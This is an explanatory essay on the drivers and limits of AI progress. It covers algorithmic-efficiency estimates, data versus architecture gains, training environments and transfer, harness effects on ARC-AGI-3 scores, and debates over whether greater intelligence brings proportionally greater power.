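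| Estimate | Yearly saving in compute | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× (1.5× to 64×) | Learning to predict text |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Selected changes from 2012 to 2023, extrapolated |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× (1× to 50×) | Best models, on many benchmarks |
| Epoch AI's overall guess | 10× (2× to 50×) | All stages of training |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× | Catch-up, all stages of training |

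Small samples make the catch-up figures especially unstable. The rates for different scores run from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, with similar performance and perhaps a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, it would compound to 5<sup>12</sup>-fold, or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

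Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, criticised the MIRI estimate in the comments on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He first argued that the high numbers came from two unusually inefficient models. The author left both out and still got 16-fold and 44-fold, and Shah accepted that he was wrong about this. He still thought the method exaggerated progress, because developers increasingly tailor models to the benchmarks. However, he agreed that 3-fold was too low for catch-up. MIRI's overall forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

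I would put little weight on any single number in the table. <br>

The estimates have such widely overlapping ranges that they barely contradict each other. Together, they make it likely that efficiency improves severalfold each year for the best models.

### Better data counted as better algorithms

Most of these estimates count any improvement that compute does not explain as "algorithmic progress". Economists measure technical progress similarly, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain. So if a developer removes spam from the training text and the model then learns more from each token, the improvement counts as algorithmic progress, even though the network and the learning method have not changed. Beren Millidge makes this criticism in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*.

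The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026). They trained small models using different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10<sup>19</sup> operations, the newest text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

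Together, the two savings amount to less than their product. Multiplying them gives 44-fold, but Patel and Han report a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The gains from data and design overlap, much as those from the separate improvements did in Gundlach's experiments.

The result may not hold for the largest models. A small network has little capacity to waste on bad text, so careful selection may help it more than it helps a large one. Some design improvements are also useful only at scale, for instance by keeping long training runs stable. Patel and Han warn that their experiment would miss much of that benefit.

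Text is part of a model's environment, as the first section defines it. Much of what forecasters call better algorithms therefore comes from the environment rather than from scale or architecture, and these gains can run out for different reasons. Developers can gain only so much by filtering the same web pages again, and it is unclear how far AI-written text can replace new human text.

### The bitter lesson

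Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes the best-known argument for scale over design in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that 70 years of AI research favour general methods that can use more and more computation. Researchers repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress levelled off, and simpler methods with far more compute overtook those programs.

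In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search rather than human ideas about strategy. In Go, early programs used human knowledge to avoid search, and later ones succeeded through search and self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on human knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed edge detectors. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

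Search and learning are themselves designs that somebody had to invent, and many general learning methods make poor use of extra compute. LSTMs and Transformers both learn from raw text with hardly any built-in knowledge of language, so Sutton's rule gives no reason to prefer either. Yet Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the difference between them amounted to a factor of several hundred in compute efficiency by 2023.

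Sutton's essay is compatible with this reply. He accepts that modern vision systems build in convolution, which applies the same pattern detector at every position in an image, and he wants researchers to build in "meta-methods" that can discover the rest. His examples also fit the idea of crossing curves, since learning systems start behind programs full of human knowledge but improve faster with compute and overtake them.

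Sutton's lesson is therefore mainly about which designs to look for. It is good evidence against hand-coding knowledge but weak evidence that enlarging today's systems will be enough, because each success Sutton cites required a change of method as well as faster computers. Patel and Han make a related point about Transformers. They think research on model design helped mainly by making larger training runs possible, a benefit that measuring compute savings would largely leave out.

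### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, helps show how far better methods can replace a larger training run. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it was probably the first GPT model whose final training run used less compute than its predecessor's. It still scored 2.65 on the *Rosetta Stone* scale at its high setting, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5.

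Epoch AI attributes this to post-training, the stage that follows pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Until late 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods then taught models to reason at length before answering, and extra post-training began to improve performance greatly. In Epoch AI's example, a developer who had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

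With the average k of 0.168, we can estimate what the gap between the two models would have cost in scale alone:

e<sup>(2.65 − 2.09) / 0.168</sup> ≈ 28

OpenAI would have needed about 28 times GPT-4.5's training compute to reach GPT-5's score with GPT-4.5's methods. The estimate rises to about 106 times with the lowest value of k from the LLaMA families and falls to about 16 times with the highest.

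Scaling did work for GPT-4.5, though. The model used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, and *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* finds that its results were at least as good as the trend in Meta's models predicted. By the *Rosetta Stone* figures, tenfold compute should add about 0.39 units, and GPT-4.5 scored 0.49 above GPT-4. But rivals had found cheaper ways to improve their models. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI told the news site Transformer that he believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

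Epoch AI reports that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. On the same scale, o3 scored 0.91 above GPT-4. A threefold increase in compute should add only 0.168 × ln 3 = 0.18, or about a fifth of that gain. Larger training runs therefore seem to account for a much smaller share of progress in this period than the average of roughly half.

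Some of the compute missing from the final training run was used elsewhere. Reasoning models use far more compute when they answer, which the training figure doesn't include. OpenAI's total spending on research compute probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so finding the better training method may have taken more compute than the method saved in the final run. A larger model may also have written some of the training data for a smaller one.

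Better design had made scale less important for a while by giving developers a new way to use compute in post-training. But post-training could not keep producing gains from so little compute for long either. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, two such increases make it equal to pre-training, and each further increase then takes about as much compute as enlarging the whole run. For that reason, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

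### Where the likeness to brains holds and where it fails

In both brains and language models, design affects how much is gained from each increase in size. The number of cortical neurons rises faster with brain size in primates than in whales, so the difference between the two designs is small in small brains and about eightfold in brains the size of ours. The gap between Transformers and LSTMs also seems to widen with model size. Comparing only small brains or small models would therefore badly underestimate the advantage of the better design.

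The analogy is weaker when forecasters treat a larger training run as a larger brain. Human brains are three times the size of chimpanzee brains. A developer who triples a model's parameters to match that difference must also triple its training text to follow Hoffmann's advice. That takes nine times the compute, or about 16 months of growth at the fivefold yearly rate that Epoch AI reports for the largest training runs. With k at 0.168, nine times the compute adds about 0.37 capability units, roughly a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This improvement is substantial but much smaller than the difference between a chimpanzee and a person seems to be. Either larger brains improved our ancestors' abilities more than additional parameters and text improve Transformers, or most of the human advantage came from something else.

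Language models also need far more data than people. Chinchilla learned from about 1.4 trillion tokens, whereas a child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that models have recently become much better at learning from few examples. He thinks developers have mostly given them broader and better data. Counting words exaggerates the gap between models and children, because a child also sees, touches and acts, though blind children also learn language well.

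Under the scaling law, tripling the size of a brain should help little without much more experience to learn from. Human childhood is longer than a chimpanzee's, but human eyes and ears do not take in three times as much each day. If extra neurons helped our ancestors anyway, they probably did so partly by letting them learn more from the same experience, and the formula for L(N, D) does not show how to build a network that does the same.

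## Does general ability depend on the training environment?

Developers can train an AI system on text, games, maths problems or software projects, and this choice may determine whether it acquires one skill or many. So far, training systems to predict text has produced much broader abilities than training them on any game. Further training on particular tasks usually helps with similar tasks, but its effect on very different ones is hard to predict.

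### Can a learner be general at all?

In a 2017 essay, Chollet denied that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems.

Three coin flips show why the theorem is true. They can come out in eight ways. Suppose a method sees the first two flips and has to guess the third. Two of the eight sequences start with two heads, and the third flip is heads in one and tails in the other, so either guess is right half the time. The same is true for every other pair of first flips, so every method guesses right in four of the eight sequences.

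In the reply that MIRI published, Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but denies that it matters, because the real world is not an average of all possible worlds. It is full of patterns, and some methods find a wider range of them than others. His example is Laplace's rule of succession. If a coin has landed heads M times and tails N times, the rule gives

P(next flip is heads) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

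This is 1/2 before any flips, 5/6 after four heads in a row, and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule does not assume that the coin favours either side.

The table compares Laplace's rule with two rules that never learn, one that always puts the chance of heads at 50% and one that always puts it at 73%. It shows each rule's average loss per flip over 1,000 flips, using the same −ln p measure as for language models, so lower is better.

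| Coin | Always 50% | Always 73% | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 73% of the time | 0.693 | 0.583 | 0.587 |
| Heads 7% of the time | 0.693 | 1.240 | 0.258 |
| Fair | 0.693 | 0.812 | 0.696 |

No rule can beat the 73% rule on the coin it fits, but Laplace's rule comes very close on that coin and does far better on the other two. Laplace's rule allows for any bias, and on the fair coin, where there is nothing to learn, this makes its predictions barely worse.

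Laplace's rule is still narrow. If a coin alternates perfectly between heads and tails, the rule keeps predicting about a 50% chance of heads, while a person soon spots the pattern. Yudkowsky places Solomonoff induction above people. This ideal method considers every pattern a computer program could generate and favours shorter programs, but no real computer could run it. His ordering is only rough, so it doesn't conflict with Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument that general intelligence has no single correct score.

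Chollet also doubted that a human brain could learn to control an octopus's body, because the brain has built-in expectations about hands and eyes. Yudkowsky replies that a built-in expectation may only be a starting point. A Laplace learner that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails will first estimate a 73% chance of heads. If the coin lands heads only 7% of the time, the estimate will drop to about 13% after 1,000 flips and still be falling. People have also learned to fly aircraft and walk on the Moon, which none of their ancestors evolved to do.

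The theorem is therefore no obstacle to building a general learner. But someone had to write Laplace's rule, whereas AI developers hope that training will produce a general learner. The coin example can't show which kinds of training would do that.

### Easy paths and hard paths

Ngo set out two possible answers in 2020. The "easy paths" hypothesis is that many training environments would lead a large enough model to general intelligence, while the "hard paths" hypothesis is that few would, even if the environments contained many different tasks.

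He assumed that developers would follow Sutton's bitter lesson. If they do, what a model learns depends mostly on what its training rewards. But training can only score a model on the tasks it is given, so it doesn't directly reward being good at unfamiliar ones.

A training environment could fail to produce general intelligence even if a generally intelligent system would do best in it. Training adjusts a model in small steps, so it may stop at a set of narrow tricks if every small change from there makes performance worse, even when a larger change would make it much better. In other environments, general intelligence brings no great advantage.

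Chess seems to be a task that programs can master without general intelligence. Researchers once regarded it as a hallmark of intelligence, and later had higher hopes for Go and the strategy game StarCraft. Programs reached expert level or better at all three, but their skill didn't carry over to other tasks. Ngo thought that anyone who proposes a new task as the way to general intelligence should explain why it will produce general ability when these games did not.

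Evolution seems to offer a reply, since it produced general intelligence without anyone designing our ancestors' surroundings for that purpose. Ngo considers this poor evidence. Suppose intelligent life evolves on one suitable planet in ten, or on only one in a billion. Anybody who wonders about it lives on a planet where it did evolve, so we would make the same observation either way. (This step is disputed. Some philosophers think we should favour theories on which more observers exist, and on their view our existence does support easy paths.)

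To get around the problem, Ngo imagined giving another species as many neurons as humans have, with no extra weight or energy use. Its body would stay the same, and its brain would have perhaps a hundred million years to evolve. If easy paths are common, many species should eventually be able to do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. Ngo expected most to gain only more of the narrow abilities already useful to them. Some, for example, are too solitary to benefit from language, and others lack limbs that could use complex tools.

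That intuition is about an experiment nobody can run, but it is reasonable. It depends on whether elephants, say, would have become scientists in most histories like ours, not on the fact that they didn't in this one. As Ngo pointed out to a reader, if elephants had become scientists, they would now be asking why primates hadn't.

Crows and octopuses evolved complex behaviour separately from us and in very different surroundings, which suggests that many environments reward that much intelligence. Selection effects distort this evidence less than evidence from our own evolution, because we would be here to study these animals whether or not they were clever. But the evidence tells us little about the step from that level of intelligence to science.

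Unlike evolution, AI developers can also design the environment. They can give a model all of written language instead of waiting for it to invent a language. Ngo accepted this but thought other ingredients would be harder to supply, and nobody knew which ingredients mattered. A model might need thousands or millions of example theories to learn scientific reasoning, and simulations that allow flexible tool use are hard to build.

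### What GPT-3 changed

Readers of Ngo's argument objected that a shortage of environments was not holding AI back. They said the lack of a good simulator had never kept researchers from mastering Go. Agents still struggled with existing Atari games, and GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, had not used all of its training text once. Ngo agreed that his case was much weaker for the AI of 2020 than for the coming decades. He suggested imagining that researchers had algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times as much computing power. If they wouldn't know what to train on to get much closer to general intelligence, environments would become the bottleneck.

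One reader thought that Transformers could not reason at any size, but that a better architecture might become generally intelligent by learning from the same text. Ngo and Rohin Shah thought that a model learns to reason when its task requires it. If a Transformer could predict text well without reasoning, that was probably because the task didn't require much reasoning.

Later developments favour Ngo and Shah on this point. Transformers learned to reason at length during post-training on problems with checkable answers, without a change of architecture. But the learning method changed along with the task, so it is unclear how much the task itself contributed.

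GPT-3 was the best evidence for easy paths. It had been trained only to predict text, yet it could translate, answer questions and write simple programs after seeing a few examples. Shah had expected general AI later than many of his colleagues did, partly because hard paths seemed plausible to him. After GPT-3, he thought it more likely that designing an environment would not be so difficult, and he expected general AI sooner. Ngo also leaned towards thinking that environments mattered less than he had supposed, though he still doubted GPT-3's reasoning and suspected that the gains from training on text alone might level off.

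Text may be an unusually rich training environment because, unlike the game of Go, it covers many different activities. A model can better predict the next word of a proof, a recipe or a quarrel if it knows something about mathematics, cooking or people.

### From human text to experience

If text made general ability easier to reach, further progress could become harder when useful new text runs short. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI is getting close to that point in mathematics, coding and science, because developers have already used most of the human data that could improve a strong system, or soon will. Human text also doesn't contain discoveries that people haven't made yet.

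They propose that systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Their best example is AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more, while software checked its attempts.

Silver and Sutton admit that earlier systems of this kind never got from games to the real world. They think this is because the games were closed problems with one exact measure of success. A future system could learn from many measurable results, such as exam marks, heart rates or the strength of a new material, and the user's goal would determine which ones counted. They also mention a bolder hypothesis, that pursuing even a single reward could produce broad intelligence if the environment is complex enough, because a simple goal may then require many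 skills.

Ngo's thought experiment challenges the bolder hypothesis. Natural selection has in effect rewarded every animal for reproductive success, in the most complex environment there is, yet most lineages, such as beetles and fish, evolved abilities suited to their own ways of life rather than general intelligence. Silver and Sutton's main proposal is easier to defend, since their systems could begin with the broad knowledge that language models already have. But feedback from the real world can be slow and hard to interpret. Proof-checking software gives a reliable result almost at once, while an attempt to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide might take years to show any effect, and it would be hard to tell what had caused it.

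### How a training environment teaches

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and receives a reward when they work. An environment for a language model usually consists of a task, a simulated place to act (such as a website or a folder of program code) and a program that scores the outcome. In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times and compares its scores. Each attempt then receives an "advantage":

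A = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose a model makes eight attempts, of which two succeed and score 1 and six fail and score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all eight fail, their scores are the same, so training can't favor any attempt over the others.

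An environment can be too hard for a model to learn from through trial and error alone. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, tried to train a model with 8 billion parameters in SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. The model almost never succeeded at first, and long reinforcement learning barely helped. They had to show it expert demonstrations before it could learn from its own attempts.

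Developers now build environments to teach specific general skills. *Connect the Dots* (2026) describes several that reward a model for learning about its surroundings and passing notes to itself from one task to the next. In one, the model has to discover which ingredients combine, and good notes list which combinations worked and which failed. The developers hope the model will learn the habit of taking useful notes as well as the recipes.

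### Does the training carry over?

Liu and colleagues tested this by training a model in one of four environments and measuring its success in the other three. As the model's scores rose in its training environment, they often fell in the others. The question was therefore mainly which environment did the least damage to existing skills, rather than which taught general ones.

| Training environment | Task | Information to process | Planning needed | Performance in the other three |
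|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Find the right product in an online shop | High | Low | Medium |
| Sokoban | Push a box to a target without getting it stuck | High | High | High |
| ALFWorld | Do household chores in a text simulation | Low | Medium | Low |
| SciWorld | Carry out laboratory tasks in a text simulation | Medium | High | High |

How closely a training environment resembled the new task was a poor predictor of how much the training helped. SciWorld is close to a harder version of ALFWorld, but models did better in SciWorld after training on Sokoban, a simple box-pushing puzzle, than after training on ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues think training carries over better to new tasks when the model has to sort through more information and plan further ahead.

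Four environments are very few for establishing two causes. The researchers tested one cause directly by adding irrelevant details to what the model saw during training, without changing the tasks, and performance elsewhere consistently improved. They ran no similar test for the other cause, planning. Letting the model write out its reasoning during training also helped preserve its other abilities, even when it didn't improve performance on the task being practised.

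Other results are just as uneven. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) reviews experiments in which training on maths improved performance on logic puzzles by 13.35% but reduced it on coding by 3.23%. Adding puzzles to the maths training increased the coding loss to 22.56%. Some of these losses may be superficial, because models can also do badly when a test's instructions are worded differently from those in training.

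Training on games sometimes helps a model with very different tasks. *GlyphBench* (2026) cites the ViGaL study, in which practice on arcade games improved a model's scores on maths and on university-level questions with pictures. Researchers once hoped for something similar from chess. ViGaL may have succeeded where chess did not because its model already knew a lot of mathematics and only had to get better at using it.

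The largest gains come from a study in which the training and test tasks were closely related. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks written by experts. The model's scores rose on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. On the hardest, which consists of software projects that take hours, it solved five of 20 tasks, up from one. Four extra tasks could be luck, but luck is a hard way to explain improvement on all six benchmarks.

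The researchers compared the model's work before and after training. Before training, it often lost track of requirements, tested too little, broke things that already worked or checked its results against something unreliable. It already had most of the programming knowledge it needed, and training taught it to finish the job properly. The habits it learned might be useful well beyond programming, but all six benchmarks test software work or similar computer tasks. The researchers also read only pairs of attempts in which the model failed before training and succeeded afterward, so they could have missed new bad habits.

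These experiments don't fully fit either of Ngo's hypotheses. Text prediction gave models broad abilities, which supports the easy paths hypothesis. But further training on one kind of task can reduce that breadth, as we would expect if training rewards only performance on that task. Companies can reduce the problem by training on many kinds of task at once. But a model that becomes good at all the tasks its developers included may look general without being much better at learning something new.

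### Would better environments bring a sudden jump?

*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues against expecting better training environments to cause a burst of progress. Some people in AI had claimed that companies were using crude environments and that progress would leap ahead once they had decent ones. Redwood agreed that better environments would be important but thought they were already part of the trend in AI progress, since improving them had probably produced much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. A steady trend is the sum of many advances that each look like a breakthrough to the people making them, and it would slow down without new ones.

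AI companies can afford to improve environments. Redwood Research guessed that OpenAI would spend around $30 billion in 2025, and thought a company could sensibly put 5% of its spending into environments. A billion dollars would buy a million environments at $1,000 each. That price is not extravagant, because the compute for training on one hard programming task might itself cost between $10 and $1,000.

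Redwood's argument would fail if companies had gained almost nothing from good environments so far, or if AI systems suddenly became able to build their own. The essay treats both as possible but lacking evidence. It expects AI to help people build environments for some time before it can do so alone, which would spread the gains out. It also allows for a massive breakthrough in AI about once every ten years, so gradual gains are its default expectation, but it doesn't rule out a jump.

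None of this is evidence against Ngo's view. If companies keep improving environments at a steady rate, environments could be responsible for much of AI's progress without causing a visible break in the trend.

### New games and familiar kinds of game

The best way to test whether a model can learn something new is to give it a task it has never seen. ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet co-founded, designed ARC-AGI-3 for this purpose. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. Ordinary people can solve all of the games.

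In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, nearly four times the previous record. ARC Prize attributed this to better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

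Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. Ning thinks the pattern fits such training but can't tell from Witness what data Anthropic used. Better reasoning and practice with similar games could both have contributed. A benchmark for unfamiliar tasks is less useful once developers know what kind of task to expect.

### One model, two harnesses

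A model's score also depends on the harness it uses during the test, which is the software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's newest model in two harnesses.

In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks, which kept the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed older parts of the conversation. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

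The harness mattered more than the setting for how much the model reasons. With that setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The better score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, partly because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning doesn't have to redo it.

Astra had the same parameters in both harnesses, so the harness must have caused the difference, but that doesn't mean the harness did the reasoning. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received similar help in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reported the effect of keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores.

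| | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

In this table, the newer model adds 55 to 62 points and the memory features add 31 to 37. The comparison is rough because the 38.3% comes from OpenAI's own test. OpenAI's title describes a threefold rise, but 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%, so the two Sol figures may not cover the same games. Still, both the model and its environment clearly matter. TNW found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which wrongly attributes the effect of the memory features to the new model.

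Whether 62.7% or 99.9% is the fairer score depends on what we want to know. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, and ARC Prize believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games with it. But it makes Astra play like a person who forgets their reasoning after every move and has only a notebook to go by, while human players could remember what they had been thinking. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepts general features that any customer can use and rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. By that rule, keeping a model's reasoning is fair.

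With the memory features and its highest reasoning setting, Astra also learned quickly. It used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep this lead for longer. But the comparison covers only experience within a game, and Astra had already trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

Near-perfect scores on these games don't show that Astra can learn any job as well as a person can, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move always has the same effect. Chess, Go and StarCraft also have definite goals, but Astra went further than the programs that mastered them because it had to discover the goals itself, in games it had not seen before.

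## Does more capability bring proportionally larger effects?

More capability should bring larger effects, but in most fields the effects will probably grow more slowly than the capability. For example, an AI that learns unfamiliar games faster than people do could still take years to develop a drug, because patients in a trial don't respond any sooner when the researchers think faster. The difference in growth depends on how much of the work is thinking, and on the extent to which better thinking can replace experiments, equipment and permission.

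### Do exceptionally gifted people gain exceptional power?

In a 2017 essay that MIRI quotes at length, Chollet argued that if the brain determined how well someone solves problems, people with IQs far above the normal range would solve problems that no one else could solve, and would take over the world. They don't, so he concluded that "exceptional intelligence does not, on its own, confer you with proportionally exceptional power".

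The best data on this come from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971. His team gave the SAT, a university entrance exam, to American children under 13, and researchers have followed the high scorers for decades. A similar search by Duke University provides a second group.

| Group at about age 12 | People | Tenure at a research university |
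|---|---|---|
| SMPY, top 1% in mathematics | 1,650 | 4.1% by about age 50 |
| SMPY, top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics or verbal reasoning | 320 | 7.5% by age 38 |
| Duke, top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics or verbal reasoning | 259 | 4.3% by age 40 |

About 44% of the top SMPY group and 37% of the Duke group earned doctorates, including degrees in law and medicine, compared with a few per cent of American adults. Within the top 1%, children with higher scores later earned more doctorates and patents, so extra ability doesn't stop mattering above some threshold.

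Children in the top 1 in 10,000 for ability are a hundred times rarer than those in the top 1%, but they were at most about twice as likely to get tenure. The comparison is rough, because the groups differ in age and the studies defined research universities differently. Rarity also exaggerates the difference in ability. On an IQ scale, the cut-off for the top 1 in 10,000 is only about 21 points above the cut-off for the top 1%. Since IQ has no natural zero, we can't say what a proportional increase in achievement would be.

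Income seems to fit Chollet's view better. Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol (2023) compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. However, the average ability of men at each wage doesn't show how much wages rise with ability. If luck and family matter a lot for the highest wages, most top earners will be moderately clever, because moderately clever men far outnumber brilliant ones.

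Selection also makes the SMPY results hard to interpret. Children entered a talent search only if a school or family put them forward, and some then received special courses, so their later success didn't come from ability alone. Tenure and doctorates also don't distinguish among the people who have them, so a mathematician who founds a new field counts the same as a tenured colleague who publishes little. Many gifted people also never try to gain power.

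An older study shows how much such a selection can miss. In the 1920s, the psychologist Lewis Terman chose about 1,500 Californian children with high IQs. None of them won a Nobel Prize, but two children whose scores were too low for his group, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later did.

### How much can differences between people tell us?

Yudkowsky's main reply is that people are too alike for their differences to set a limit on AI. Suppose a new mental ability required ten genes, each present in half the population. Only one person in 1,024 (2<sup>10</sup>) would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the separate genes. Complex abilities therefore end up in nearly everyone or in nobody. On this argument, Einstein had a somewhat better version of the ordinary human brain, with no new machinery. His brain also wasn't 100 times as large as other people's or 10,000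 times faster, as an AI's might be.

This is a good reason not to treat the most powerful genius in history as an upper limit. We would see the same human geniuses whether or not a far more capable mind could do far more, so their lives are also no evidence that such a mind would be very powerful. Yudkowsky bases that claim on the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and on AlphaGo Zero's rapid mastery of Go. Go is an unusually favourable case because a computer can play out any experiment on the board almost instantly, which is not possible when testing a cancer drug.

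Gifted people also face obstacles that may not apply to AI. A commenter on *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, an online discussion of Chollet's essay, mentions social class and motivation. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, agrees with Chollet that people who changed history rarely did so through intelligence alone. His example is William James Sidis, who entered Harvard at 11 but spent much of his adult life in clerical jobs.

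Barak nevertheless thinks that a simulated population of average people would speed up science if it were large and fast enough. Chollet's argument from gifted people doesn't cover such a population, which is a better comparison for AI than a lone genius because a company can run many copies of one model at once.

### Is civilization the real problem-solver?

Chollet argued that most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in books, mathematics, computers and institutions that billions of people built over thousands of years. If he is right, civilization as a whole will create superhuman AI, and no single AI will be able to build a better one by itself, just as no single person can.

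The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and credit modern people's power to knowledge and tools rather than biology. They add that people can use AI as one of those tools, so a fair comparison is between an AI and people equipped with technology.

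Yudkowsky objects that a group often achieves much less than the sum of its members. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game over the Internet against thousands of people, who discussed each move and voted on it with advice from four strong young players. Because people share ideas slowly, a single AI with fast access to its own tools might do the work of a large group with far less total thinking.

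Chess favours the individual, though, because nobody can divide a move into parts, whereas thousands of engineers can each design a different part of an aeroplane. Kasparov's victory shows that adding people is an inefficient way to improve a single decision, but not that one mind could replace an industry.

Chollet's strongest claim is that our surroundings, not our brains, currently limit what we can do. Yudkowsky asks what observation could support the claim that people who thought ten times faster would invent nothing sooner, and Chollet's examples don't provide one. Modern science needs civilization, but extra thinking could still add to it, just as making a rectangle wider increases its area even though the rectangle also needs height.

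### Why thinking harder may not be enough

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading every published paper and thinking about it. The papers don't contain enough data, and new experiments on living cells take days, months or years. He also claims that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

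Kelly accepts that AI could speed up science, partly by simulating cells and atoms. But a simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, so researchers have to test it against reality to check that nothing important is missing.

The collider claim is too strong. Physicists sometimes find new results in old data, and cleverer ones would presumably find more. Biology provides a clearer exception. Finding a protein's shape used to take months or years in a laboratory, and DeepMind's AlphaFold can now predict many shapes accurately in minutes. AlphaFold first learned from more than 100,000 structures that people had determined experimentally, so Kelly is right that the data had to come from somewhere, but one set of experiments can make many later ones unnecessary.

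Progress can also slow because the easy discoveries come first. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that remain are the ones hardest to catch. David Thorstad, a philosopher, uses this against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. His figures come from several fields:

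- American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
- Rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.
- Computer chips kept improving at the same rate from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity fell eighteenfold, so the industry had to spend far more effort to keep up.

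Drug approvals have fallen partly because regulators have demanded stronger evidence since the 1960s, not only because ideas have become harder to find. The fall in chip research productivity is harder to attribute to other causes. The chip figures show that progress gets harder, but also that enough extra effort can make up for it. If AI multiplied research effort by 1,000 and productivity fell another eighteenfold, progress would still be about 56 times faster (1,000 / 18 ≈ 56), provided laboratories and factories could keep pace with the ideas.

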